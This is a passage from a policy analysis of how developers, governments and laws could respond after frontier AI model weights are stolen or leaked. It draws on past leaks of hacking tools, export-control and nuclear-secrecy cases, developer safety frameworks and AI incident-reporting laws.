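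Lorenc's defence has the same gap as the argument against restraint, because the identification numbers and a video were public but a working exploit apparently wasn't. The foundation had examined several attempted exploits posted on the evening of 20 October and found none that worked. Chainguard's release let attackers study the fix while almost every other PHP user was still waiting for it. The decision was less clear-cut than it looks now, though. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches, about three days before the leak. If any such attempts were succeeding, protecting some users a few hours earlier might have justified the added risk to others.

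More attempts came soon after the leak. In *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), OffSeq reports that one of its decoy servers received a request that looked like an exploit about seven hours after the leak and 16 hours before the patch. By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked.

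The first confirmed successful attacks were against decoys. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 by 26 October, on servers he had set up to be easy to attack. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports that the first successful attack on the company's own decoys came on 28 October, almost a week after the patch. By then, GreyNoise had recorded about 209,000 attempts.

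The next day, the security company Dream reported a more serious attack, in which a suspected Chinese group had used the flaws against a firewall in a network affiliated with the US government. The group had written its own version of the exploit for that firewall and combined it with a Linux flaw to gain full control, according to Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that the group took over 25 servers and describes the attack as AI-assisted.

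The response was disruptive too. Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline, and Japanese banks went offline as well. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. We can't tell from the small number of confirmed break-ins, because the rush to patch may have kept that number small. Taking a website down for a day was a reasonable precaution on 21 October, when nobody outside a few companies knew how hard the flaws were to exploit.

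Two of those companies, the security firms Calif and Trail of Bits, also showed what restraint can do after a leak. Both had working exploits and kept them private, even though everyone knew about the flaws by then and could study the patch. Trail of Bits' chief executive described his company's exploit as "production-grade", meaning that it worked on servers with ordinary settings. Sanabria, a security practitioner who followed the events, wrote in the second week that none of the public exploits seemed to work, and was thankful that the two firms hadn't released theirs. Publishing one would have saved less skilled attackers the hardest part of the work, though it would have mattered much less to the group that Dream described, which wrote its own.

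Sanabria also thought defenders had been lucky that the flaws were so hard to exploit. In July 2026, wp2shell, another flaw that affected websites, proved easier to exploit. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild under 48 hours from patch to mass exploitation* reports that attackers worked out how to exploit it from the patch within hours, and that unpatched sites were most at risk just after the patch came out.

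Some PHP servers will stay vulnerable for years. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half the vulnerable systems might never get a patch, and the PHP project no longer updates versions older than 8.2. Even servers patched in October had to be patched again. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that November's fixes included another one for PHP2Shell because the first was incomplete.

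### Early warnings and slow patches

The table compares when defenders got help and when the misuse began. Times count from the day the tool or the information became public, or from FireEye's announcement.

| Case | When defenders got a fix or countermeasures | First known misuse | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | 31 days before | Within days | Over 200,000 WannaCry victims; about $10 billion in damage from NotPetya |
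| Hacking Team | 3 days after, for the first Flash flaw | Within 2 days | No reliable total |
| FireEye | The same day | None known | None known from the tools |
| Cobalt Strike | Gradually, with court action from 2023 | Years before the court action | Over 68 attacks on health organisations by groups using cracked copies |
| PHP | About 23 hours after | One attempt about 3 days before; first confirmed successes within 6 days after | 25 servers in one reported campaign; hundreds of websites offline |

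EternalBlue had the earliest fix but caused by far the most damage, so the table alone doesn't show that early warnings work. The tools were too different to compare directly, because EternalBlue was a reliable exploit that a worm could use to spread by itself, while FireEye's tools were mostly variations on ones attackers already had.

Comparisons within each case are better evidence. In the same month and the same health service, WannaCry infected organisations with unpatched or unsupported computers. Criminals got Hacking Team's first Flash exploit before Adobe released a patch, and an immediate report to Adobe would have shortened that gap. The PHP developers could have avoided the race in October 2026 if they had fixed the first flaw when they noticed it in 2024.

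The PHP case also shows that silence isn't always harmful. The developers told the public nothing for ten weeks, but they were working on a fix and had told distributors about it. The NSA kept quiet with Microsoft, the only company that could write the patch. After a theft, an owner should first tell the people who can do something about it, which is often possible without telling everyone else.

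### What changes when the stolen tool is a model

An exploit depends on a particular flaw and stops working on any computer where that flaw has been patched. No patch can stop a leaked model from writing exploits. The nearest equivalent is to patch the flaws the model can find, and defenders have already used Mythos Preview to find and fix many of them.

How much fixing flaws helps depends on how many an attacker finds. Suppose defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws that a leaked model could find in a hospital's software. If an attacker's copy finds one of these flaws at random, there is a 10% chance that the flaw is still open. If it finds ten, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Fixing 99% of the flaws would lower that 65% to about 10%, so the last few fixes greatly reduce the risk.

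The calculation probably overstates the risk if defenders use the same model, because both sides would probably find many of the same flaws. But it understates the risk for software that nobody updates. New programs also bring new flaws, so defenders would have to keep searching for as long as anyone used the leaked model.

A developer whose model is stolen could do better than Hacking Team did. If it has run the model on other people's software, it already has a list of flaws that the thief's copy is likely to find. It can report each flaw to the people who maintain the software, whether or not the law requires it to report the theft. It could do this before it knows whether the thief will publish the weights, just as the NSA warned Microsoft before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

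FireEye's countermeasures would be harder to imitate. Its detection rules worked because every copy of a tool contained the same recognisable code, whereas a model can write a different program for each attack. A developer could still publish the methods the model tends to use, such as the order of the steps it takes to break into a network, but attackers could instruct their copy to vary them.

Fortra's approach transfers better to leaked models, at least very large ones. Police found cracked copies of Cobalt Strike by tracing the servers that criminals used to run attacks, and a leaked model that needs dozens of data-centre chips also has to run on servers. If criminals sold access to it, investigators could buy an account, trace the servers and ask the hosting company to shut them down. This would not stop an intelligence service with its own data centre, and it would do very little about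 a model small enough to run on a laptop.

A stolen exploit becomes less useful as people patch their computers, and each use may help defenders discover the flaw, so a spy agency has a reason to use it sparingly. A thief with a stolen model has less reason to hold back, because using the model to find one flaw doesn't make it any worse at finding the next.

A stolen model loses value mainly when equally good open-weight models appear. Their release doesn't remove the danger the way patching a flaw everywhere does. The stolen model is still as capable as it was on the day of the theft, and defenders now have to deal with the newer models as well.

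The lessons from hacking tools apply best when the feared harm is hacking. Microsoft could write one patch and send it to hundreds of millions of computers. If a model helps somebody make a pathogen, countermeasures such as vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and checks on people who order DNA take months or years to put in place. A developer worried about that kind of misuse therefore has more reason to keep a leaked model from anyone who doesn't already have it.

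## What export control and official secrecy do after a breach

Governments faced this problem long before AI developers did. They have lost centrifuge drawings, machine tools and bomb designs, and each time they had to decide whether to keep controlling what had gotten out. US officials have taken different positions on how publication affects a controlled secret.

### Material that is already public

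The Commerce Department controls exports of software and technology with both civilian and military uses, while the State Department controls exports of weapons and the technical data for making them. Under both sets of rules, sending a file to someone abroad can count as an export.

The US Commerce Department's export controls generally end at publication. The rule, *§ 734.7 Published* in the government's online eCFR, exempts unclassified technology or software once the public can get it and pass it on without restriction, for example from an open website. Without such an exemption, a professor might need a licence to post a paper.

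The exemption doesn't depend on the owner's consent. When Commerce revised the definition in 2016, one commenter said it didn't address information "posted by someone other than the rightful owner". Commerce agreed and replied in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that other laws cover such cases. Read literally, the rule means that a company's weights leave Commerce's control when a thief posts them on a public site, though the thief may still go to prison for stealing them. A thief who gives the weights to one foreign intelligence service hasn't published them, so any export control on them still applies.

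The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed that weapons data published without government approval should stay controlled, and that anyone who passed it on knowing the approval was missing would commit a violation. Export Law Blog called this a Catch-22, since published information would be free of control only if the government had agreed to its publication. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Revisions to Definition of Export and Related Definitions* (2016) explains that the department left the change out of that year's rule and put it off to a later one. Lawyers still warn clients not to rely on publication to free data from control. Centre Law Group's *Publication is not a Panacea* advises that weapons data escapes control only if its release followed the department's rules or had its explicit authorisation.

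Under the State Department's approach, a thief cannot change a file's legal status by posting it, while the Commerce Department's approach avoids turning the thousands of people who might later download the file into lawbreakers.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a category for the weights of advanced closed models to the Commerce Department's control list. Exporting the weights to most countries would have required a licence if the model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), officials thought weights would be even easier to smuggle than chips, because anyone who has copied them can send them anywhere instantly.

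The rule exempted open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that nobody can contain the distribution of weights once they are published. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The threshold would therefore have risen whenever a company published a bigger model, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out. The exemption reflected marginal risk, since a licence achieves little if the buyer can download something better for free.

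A leak might have raised the threshold too, because the rule used the general exemption's definition of "published". Suppose one company had trained a closed model with 8 × 10²⁶ operations, a rival had trained one with 5 × 10²⁶, and the best open-weight model had used 10²⁶. The rule would have controlled both closed models. If a thief had posted the first company's weights, the rival's model would have become exempt as well, even though nobody had stolen it. The drafters could have prevented this by counting only models that developers had published on purpose.

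Nobody ever tested the point, because in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Commerce did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026, as part of a new rule on chips.

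The Commerce Department now appears to have no standing export control specifically for model weights, but it can still restrict a particular model by letter. On 12 June 2026, it told Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

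Anthropic's defence resembled the argument against restraint. A tester had found a way round Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic said it exposed only minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could find. The government considered the bypass much more serious. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

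The legal basis for the letter was uncertain because Anthropic's users never receive the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt "releases" the model's technology, but says that giving somebody access to the weights probably does. Export law therefore fits a copied file better than a hosted service, but a licence requirement is unlikely to stop somebody who has already stolen the file.

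Governments can still control what a thief needs to use the file. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that export controls can work even after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious chokepoint. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that rescinded the weights control, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. It also requires a licence for most exports of these chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where Commerce fears smuggling.

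The stated aim covers running advanced models as well as training them, so the rule could make it harder for a Chinese company to run stolen weights in a rented Malaysian data centre. It would not affect chips the company already had in China.

### Centrifuges for Pakistan and Libya

Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs. Gas centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. In the early 1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for Urenco, a European consortium. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and a list of suppliers.

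The list of suppliers may have been as useful as the centrifuge designs. Pakistan couldn't make the special steel, the vacuum valves or the inverters, which control a centrifuge's speed, so its agents bought them in Europe and North America. Governments were slow to react. Britain restricted inverter exports in 1978, after Pakistan had bought some, and Pakistan began buying components to build its own. By the early 1980s it was making weapons-grade uranium. Export controls had at most delayed a determined state with good engineers.

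Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya received drawings, a bomb design and many centrifuge parts, and ordered enough parts for about 10,000 centrifuges. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had the ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. In December, Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme.

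The seizure wasn't the only cause, because Libya had begun secret talks with Britain and the United States in March. But it gave the negotiators proof that Libya was still buying parts, and it kept thousands of them from a country that had never built a working enrichment plant. Intercepting parts was still useful almost 28 years after Khan left the Netherlands with the designs.

Export control worked less well against Iran than against Libya. Iran began buying designs and parts from the same network in 1987 and was enriching uranium by 2006. Successful smuggling is also less likely to become public than a seizure, so the known cases probably make the controls look more effective than they were. Still, these cases show that even governments needed years of work after they had the drawings.

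### Milling machines for Soviet submarines

In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four large milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms company, supplied the computers that controlled them. Smoothly shaped propellers are quieter, which makes submarines harder to find. Western countries had agreed not to sell the Soviet Union machines this advanced, so Toshiba Machine described them to the Japanese government as a simpler model.

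An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale in 1985, and it became a public scandal in 1987. By then the machines had been running in a Leningrad shipyard for years, and no Western government could get them back. Japan nevertheless lengthened prison sentences for illegal exports and barred Toshiba Machine for a year from exporting to communist countries. Norway also tightened its controls, and the United States later banned imports for three years from the two companies directly involved.

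How much the machines helped quiet Soviet submarines is disputed. The submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived, and a Norwegian police investigation found that companies in other Western countries had made similar sales. A sceptic who said in 1987 that the capability had already leaked would have been largely right about those four machines.

Tighter export controls could still affect the next sale. Machine tools wear out, need spare parts and software, and eventually fall behind newer ones. A stolen model also falls behind its successors, but its weights don't wear out, so cutting off support hurts the holder less.

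### The hydrogen bomb article

In March 1979, a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a small American magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote it, had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. The government relied on a law that makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. The judge didn't think the article would enable anybody to build a bomb at home, but he feared it could help a medium-sized country get one sooner.

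While the magazine appealed, a researcher found sensitive weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, where staff had put them by mistake. The government maintained that the reports were still secret. On 16 September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The letter covered much of the same material as Morland's article. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

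The government accepted a version of the argument against restraint when it gave up the court order blocking Morland's article. It was right to, because keeping the article out of a magazine could no longer hide what a newspaper had already printed. But it kept the secrecy law, went on classifying other details of weapons design, and continued to control plutonium and enriched uranium. Very few countries have built a hydrogen bomb since, partly because it takes an ordinary atomic bomb to set one off.

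### Skill that nobody wrote down

A design also leaves out some of what a builder needs to know. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. He found that none succeeded using only published papers, and that every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Those people often couldn't say which of their steps were essential. Such unwritten skill is called tacit knowledge. In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons depend on it so heavily that the ability to design them could fade as experienced designers retire.

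The United States had this problem with a material called Fogbank, which it uses in some of its warheads. When it tried to make Fogbank again in the 2000s, after a break of more than a decade, the new batches didn't work properly. Engineers eventually found that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential and that their modern process was removing it. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they hadn't recorded it. A spy who had stolen every document about Fogbank would have had the same problem.

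### The printed gun

In May 2013, an American group called Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered the group to take them down while officials decided whether they were weapons data. The group complied, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the order violated its right to free speech. In 2018, the government settled and agreed to let it publish. Several states sued to block the settlement, and litigation continued into the 2020s. Throughout, anyone could find the Liberator files online with a little searching.

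Control failed here because the file supplied most of what someone needed to make a gun. A printer's owner could make one with little effort and few materials beyond plastic and a nail for the firing pin. But the gun still needed ammunition. When Japanese police arrested a man in 2014 for printing guns, they reported finding none, and ammunition is much harder to buy in Japan than a printer.

Commerce took over export control of most such guns from State in 2020 and added an exception to its exemption for published information. According to the eCFR, a file that a printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun, or its frame or receiver, stays under control even if it is posted online. Some published encryption software also stays under control. Commerce has long treated encryption code printed in a book differently from the same code in electronic form, which a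 computer can run at once. Weights resemble the electronic version, so Commerce could write a similar exception for leaked weights.

Such an exception would give the government grounds to act against American websites, but it wouldn't remove copies abroad or on people's own computers. It also can't stop someone else from designing a better gun. In 2020, another group published the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that people can make without commercial gun parts, and rebels in Myanmar later used it against the army.

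### Leaked documents that stay classified

Under a 2009 presidential order, a leak doesn't automatically declassify US government information. After WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables in 2010, the White House told federal employees that the cables were still classified, and the Air Force blocked the *New York Times* website on its computers.

One reason leaked information stays classified is that officials would otherwise reward leakers by giving them the power to declassify. Another is that an official reaction could reveal to a foreign government whether a leaked document is genuine, complete or up to date. In 2022, the US Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a secret prison in Poland, although newspapers and a European court had already described it. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, objecting that judges shouldn't have to pretend not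 to know what everyone else knows.

Keeping leaked files classified can also hurt the wrong people. In 2011, the US government told lawyers for Guantánamo prisoners that leaked files about their clients were still classified. The lawyers had to follow special rules for handling documents that any newspaper reader could open, and that the foreign governments they were meant to be kept from could read freely.

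An AI developer has a similar reason not to say whether an upload such as numbat is genuine, but it can still warn defenders privately.

### Where model weights fit

In the table, control does most where the thing that escaped still needed something scarce.

| What got out | What was still scarce | What control could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge designs | Special materials, precise parts, engineering skill | Delay some states for years and help to stop Libya |
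| Milling machines | Newer machines, spare parts | Limit further sales |
| How a hydrogen bomb works | Plutonium or enriched uranium, unwritten skill | Keep the bomb out of most countries' reach |
| Printed gun files | Ammunition, in some countries | Very little |
| Classified documents | Official confirmation | Leave readers unsure what is genuine |

Model weights, like the gun files, can be used by someone who lacks the unwritten skill that went into making them, because the results of that skill are in the file. A centrifuge drawing describes a machine that somebody still has to build, but the weights are the finished product, and every copy works as well as the original. Somebody who wanted to train a better model would still need the skill.

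A very large model also resembles a centrifuge programme because it is useless without expensive hardware. But chips are harder to police than centrifuge parts. A shipload of centrifuge parts is suspicious anywhere, whereas millions of ordinary businesses use data-centre chips, and a criminal can rent some by the hour without importing anything. As computing gets cheaper, a leaked model that needs a cluster today may become easier to run, and so more like the gun files, without any change to the model.

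How much governments can still control after a model leaks also depends on what someone wants to do with it. If the aim is to break into computers, the model's output is itself the weapon, and copying it takes no effort. If the aim is to make a pathogen, the output is only advice, and governments can still control the materials and equipment, just as they kept controlling plutonium after Morland's article.

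Weights differ from every design in the table because a model can answer questions. The laboratories Collins studied needed to talk to somebody who had built the laser, because they couldn't work out from a drawing what they were doing wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security worried in 2025 that a model could give non-experts laboratory protocols and help with troubleshooting, which is part of what an experienced colleague does. A model can't pass on what nobody has put into words, such as the need for the impurity in Fogbank, but it might help a novice work out why each attempt failed. Unwritten skill may therefore give less protection against a leaked model than the historical record suggests, especially if the model is good enough to guide experiments.

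## What company policies and laws say about a leaked model

The US Commerce Department has a rule on whether a controlled file stays controlled after it is published, but AI companies have mostly left the equivalent question open. The large American developers each publish a safety framework, which sets out the abilities the company considers dangerous and the protections a model with those abilities needs. Some frameworks let a company lower its protections because of what a competitor does. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework appears to cover what happens to the company's promises after somebody steals its own weights, so the answer has to come from rules written for other situations.

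### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Before release, a model at the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

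OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It has to meet four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

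On a plain reading, a leak of OpenAI's own model wouldn't trigger the clause. It concerns "another frontier AI model developer", and a thief who posts a file hasn't developed anything. The clause would fit better if a rival company stole the model and sold access without filters, because a frontier developer would then have released a High system. It's less clear whether the clause covers a leak of a rival's own model. The rival developed the system but didn't choose to release it, and may have had good safeguards on its servers.

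If OpenAI read the clause generously and applied it to a leak of its own model, the second condition would still rule out most adjustments. In the earlier invented example of a very large leaked model, a service without safeguards newly enabled 480 out of 1,000 misusers, which is hard to call no meaningful increase. The third condition would require OpenAI to confirm the leaked file was genuine, which it might have good reason not to do. The fourth would achieve almost nothing, because a stolen copy may have no safeguards, and even a single weak filter would be more protective than that.

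A leak could also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly, through the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders that advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Among other things, the group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" of models that have crossed the thresholds. A stolen OpenAI model running in somebody else's data centre fits that description fairly well. The group could therefore count the leak when it judges the remaining risk, even if the four conditions weren't met. It would still have to conclude that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, but the framework gives it a lot of discretion over what counts as sufficient.

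A leak shouldn't change how OpenAI rates a model, at least in biology and chemistry. OpenAI rates a model High in those areas if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so a model that leaked in 2026 isn't part of the baseline, however many people have downloaded it.

These rules may not last much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, announced that the company would revise the framework after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its Astra model might be Critical for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical under the existing framework. OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement by early December.

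### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, took effect in July. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to argue for the industry measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

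Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which each company's caution achieves little unless the others are cautious too. If one developer stopped to add protections while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. That could make the world more dangerous. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

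A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy already allowed the company to consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures. The rewrite moved that reasoning to the centre of the policy. This is a smaller change than Anthropic's account suggests, because the company wrote that its old policy took no account of whether other developers took the same measures.

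The new industry recommendations treat theft as one of the ways a model can lead to catastrophe. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic thinks its developer should be able to make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products "or via theft of model weights". For models that could help design new weapons of these kinds, the case has to cover well-funded groups as well. Making that case probably requires security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to stop most operations by the best state hackers.

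After a public leak, the developer can no longer make the argument about theft, but it can still make the one about its products. Anthropic's plan for its own models is also firmer than its advice to the industry. For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain its current filters, access controls and monitoring, or stronger ones. It can change the details but not lower the standard. The promise has no exception for a competitor's conduct or a theft, so a leak wouldn't release Anthropic from it.

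An older part of the policy's reasoning supports the same conclusion. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its security for such models didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders. It explained that the danger came from many people having an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than from theft. A company that removed its filters after a private theft would itself be giving many people an unguarded model.

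The policy gives much less guidance on a model like Mythos, whose main danger is hacking. None of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about hacking. They cover known chemical or biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and automated research.

### When Anthropic's promises depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy contains three promises that depend on competitors. The first two cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or would dramatically speed up AI progress.

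| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What a leak might change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary | Anthropic might doubt that the risk is still contained if one of their models leaks |
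| One competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay | Nothing obvious |

A leak comes closest to releasing Anthropic from the first promise. If competitors could download its most advanced model, Anthropic might reasonably conclude that it had lost its lead, even though none of them had built an equal model. If the model were stolen but not published, Anthropic would have to decide whether the thief was a competitor. A rival company clearly would be, but a spy agency that only wanted to read foreign mail probably wouldn't.

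Anthropic can also justify going ahead with a marginal risk argument, that its models add little to the risk "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it uses this argument when the risk from the whole industry is high, it requires itself to compare its models and protections with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of going ahead, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the decision must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint some of the directors.

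A stolen copy of Claude might count as one of those other systems. But "unavoidably" fits it badly, since better security might have prevented the theft. If a company could cite its own security failure as a reason for weaker safeguards, it would have less reason to prevent the failure.

The policy doesn't force Anthropic to use any of these exceptions. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it.

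### The case for exceptions and the case against

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an internal body to approve a documented safety case before a model's wide release, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by the policy tracker ConductAtlas. The company also acknowledges that its security measures achieve their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. The framework's February 2025 version went further, warning that Google's own use of it might depend on whether others adopted similar rules.

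This is a fair point about security. If three companies have equally dangerous models and two of the companies are easy to steal from, a thief doesn't need the third company's model. The point applies less well to filters on a hosted service, which still stop people who can't run a stolen copy.

The best argument for exceptions is honesty. If a company would break an unconditional promise under pressure, it does better to say in advance when it would do so and to accept conditions, such as a public announcement or a board vote. Outsiders can then at least check whether it met those conditions. An unconditional promise also does harm if a careful company keeps it, falls behind, and loses its influence over how others build AI.

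Critics can answer that the company decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and earns money if it decides that they do. Each company can also point to another's weaker protections, which is the kind of spiral that worried Glover. More general criticisms of the frameworks strengthen these objections. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the blog AI Lab Watch, finds the 2025 text better than its predecessor, but objects that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it rarely specifies how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes that version's stronger security standard but criticises its reliance on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

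Whichever side is right about competitors, the case for exceptions is weaker after a leak. Anthropic's reasoning depends on a careless rival gaining customers and influence while the careful company holds back. A criminal group with a stolen model gains neither, and it doesn't determine how fast the industry moves. The reasoning applies only if the thief is a frontier developer, or if a public leak helps other developers catch up.

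### Whom the developer has to tell

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, but they differ widely in how they treat a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports. The Code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and they can show that they comply with the Act by following it. The Code lists the theft of weights among serious cybersecurity breaches, so the developer has to report a theft even if no one has misused the copy.

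California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, only if it "results in death or bodily injury", though one injury is enough. A developer must also report harm its model contributed to if the harm reaches the law's better-known threshold for "catastrophic risk", which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

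New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report a theft of model weights if the theft provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments largely replaced this with California's definitions but kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's.

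| | When a theft of weights is reportable | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Always | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 5 days after the developer becomes aware |
| California, SB 53 | If it results in death or injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | If it results in death or injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that it happened |

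Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California, though, the theft of a model doesn't count as a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt. A developer that fears an attack tomorrow with its stolen model therefore has no duty under this rule to tell the state today.

The deadlines also depend on what the developer knows, and after a public leak it may never learn that a copy was used in an attack. The reports go to officials, so the public might not hear about them.

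### Duties for the model still on sale

None of the three laws has a clause that lets a developer drop the safeguards on its hosted model because somebody else has a copy. The EU Code comes closest to requiring tighter safeguards. A company has to justify its judgement that a model's risks are acceptable, and update its report to the AI Office if something seriously undermines that justification. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, gives a serious incident as an example of a reason to update. If a company finds that the risk is no longer acceptable, the Code requires it to act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.

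The Code requires signatories to protect a model against theft only until its weights become "publicly available for download" or the company securely deletes them. It doesn't specify who must have made the weights available, so on a literal reading the company's duty ends even if a thief posts them. That may be harmless for the leaked version, since there is little left to protect.

The effect on other companies would be more harmful. The Code also exempts from its security commitment any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. If the best model in the world leaked, the same literal reading would exempt every weaker closed model, much as the abandoned US export rule might have freed rivals' models from licensing. The AI Office could reject that reading, and would have good reason to, because many of those weaker models might still be better at particular dangerous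 tasks than anything criminals can run.

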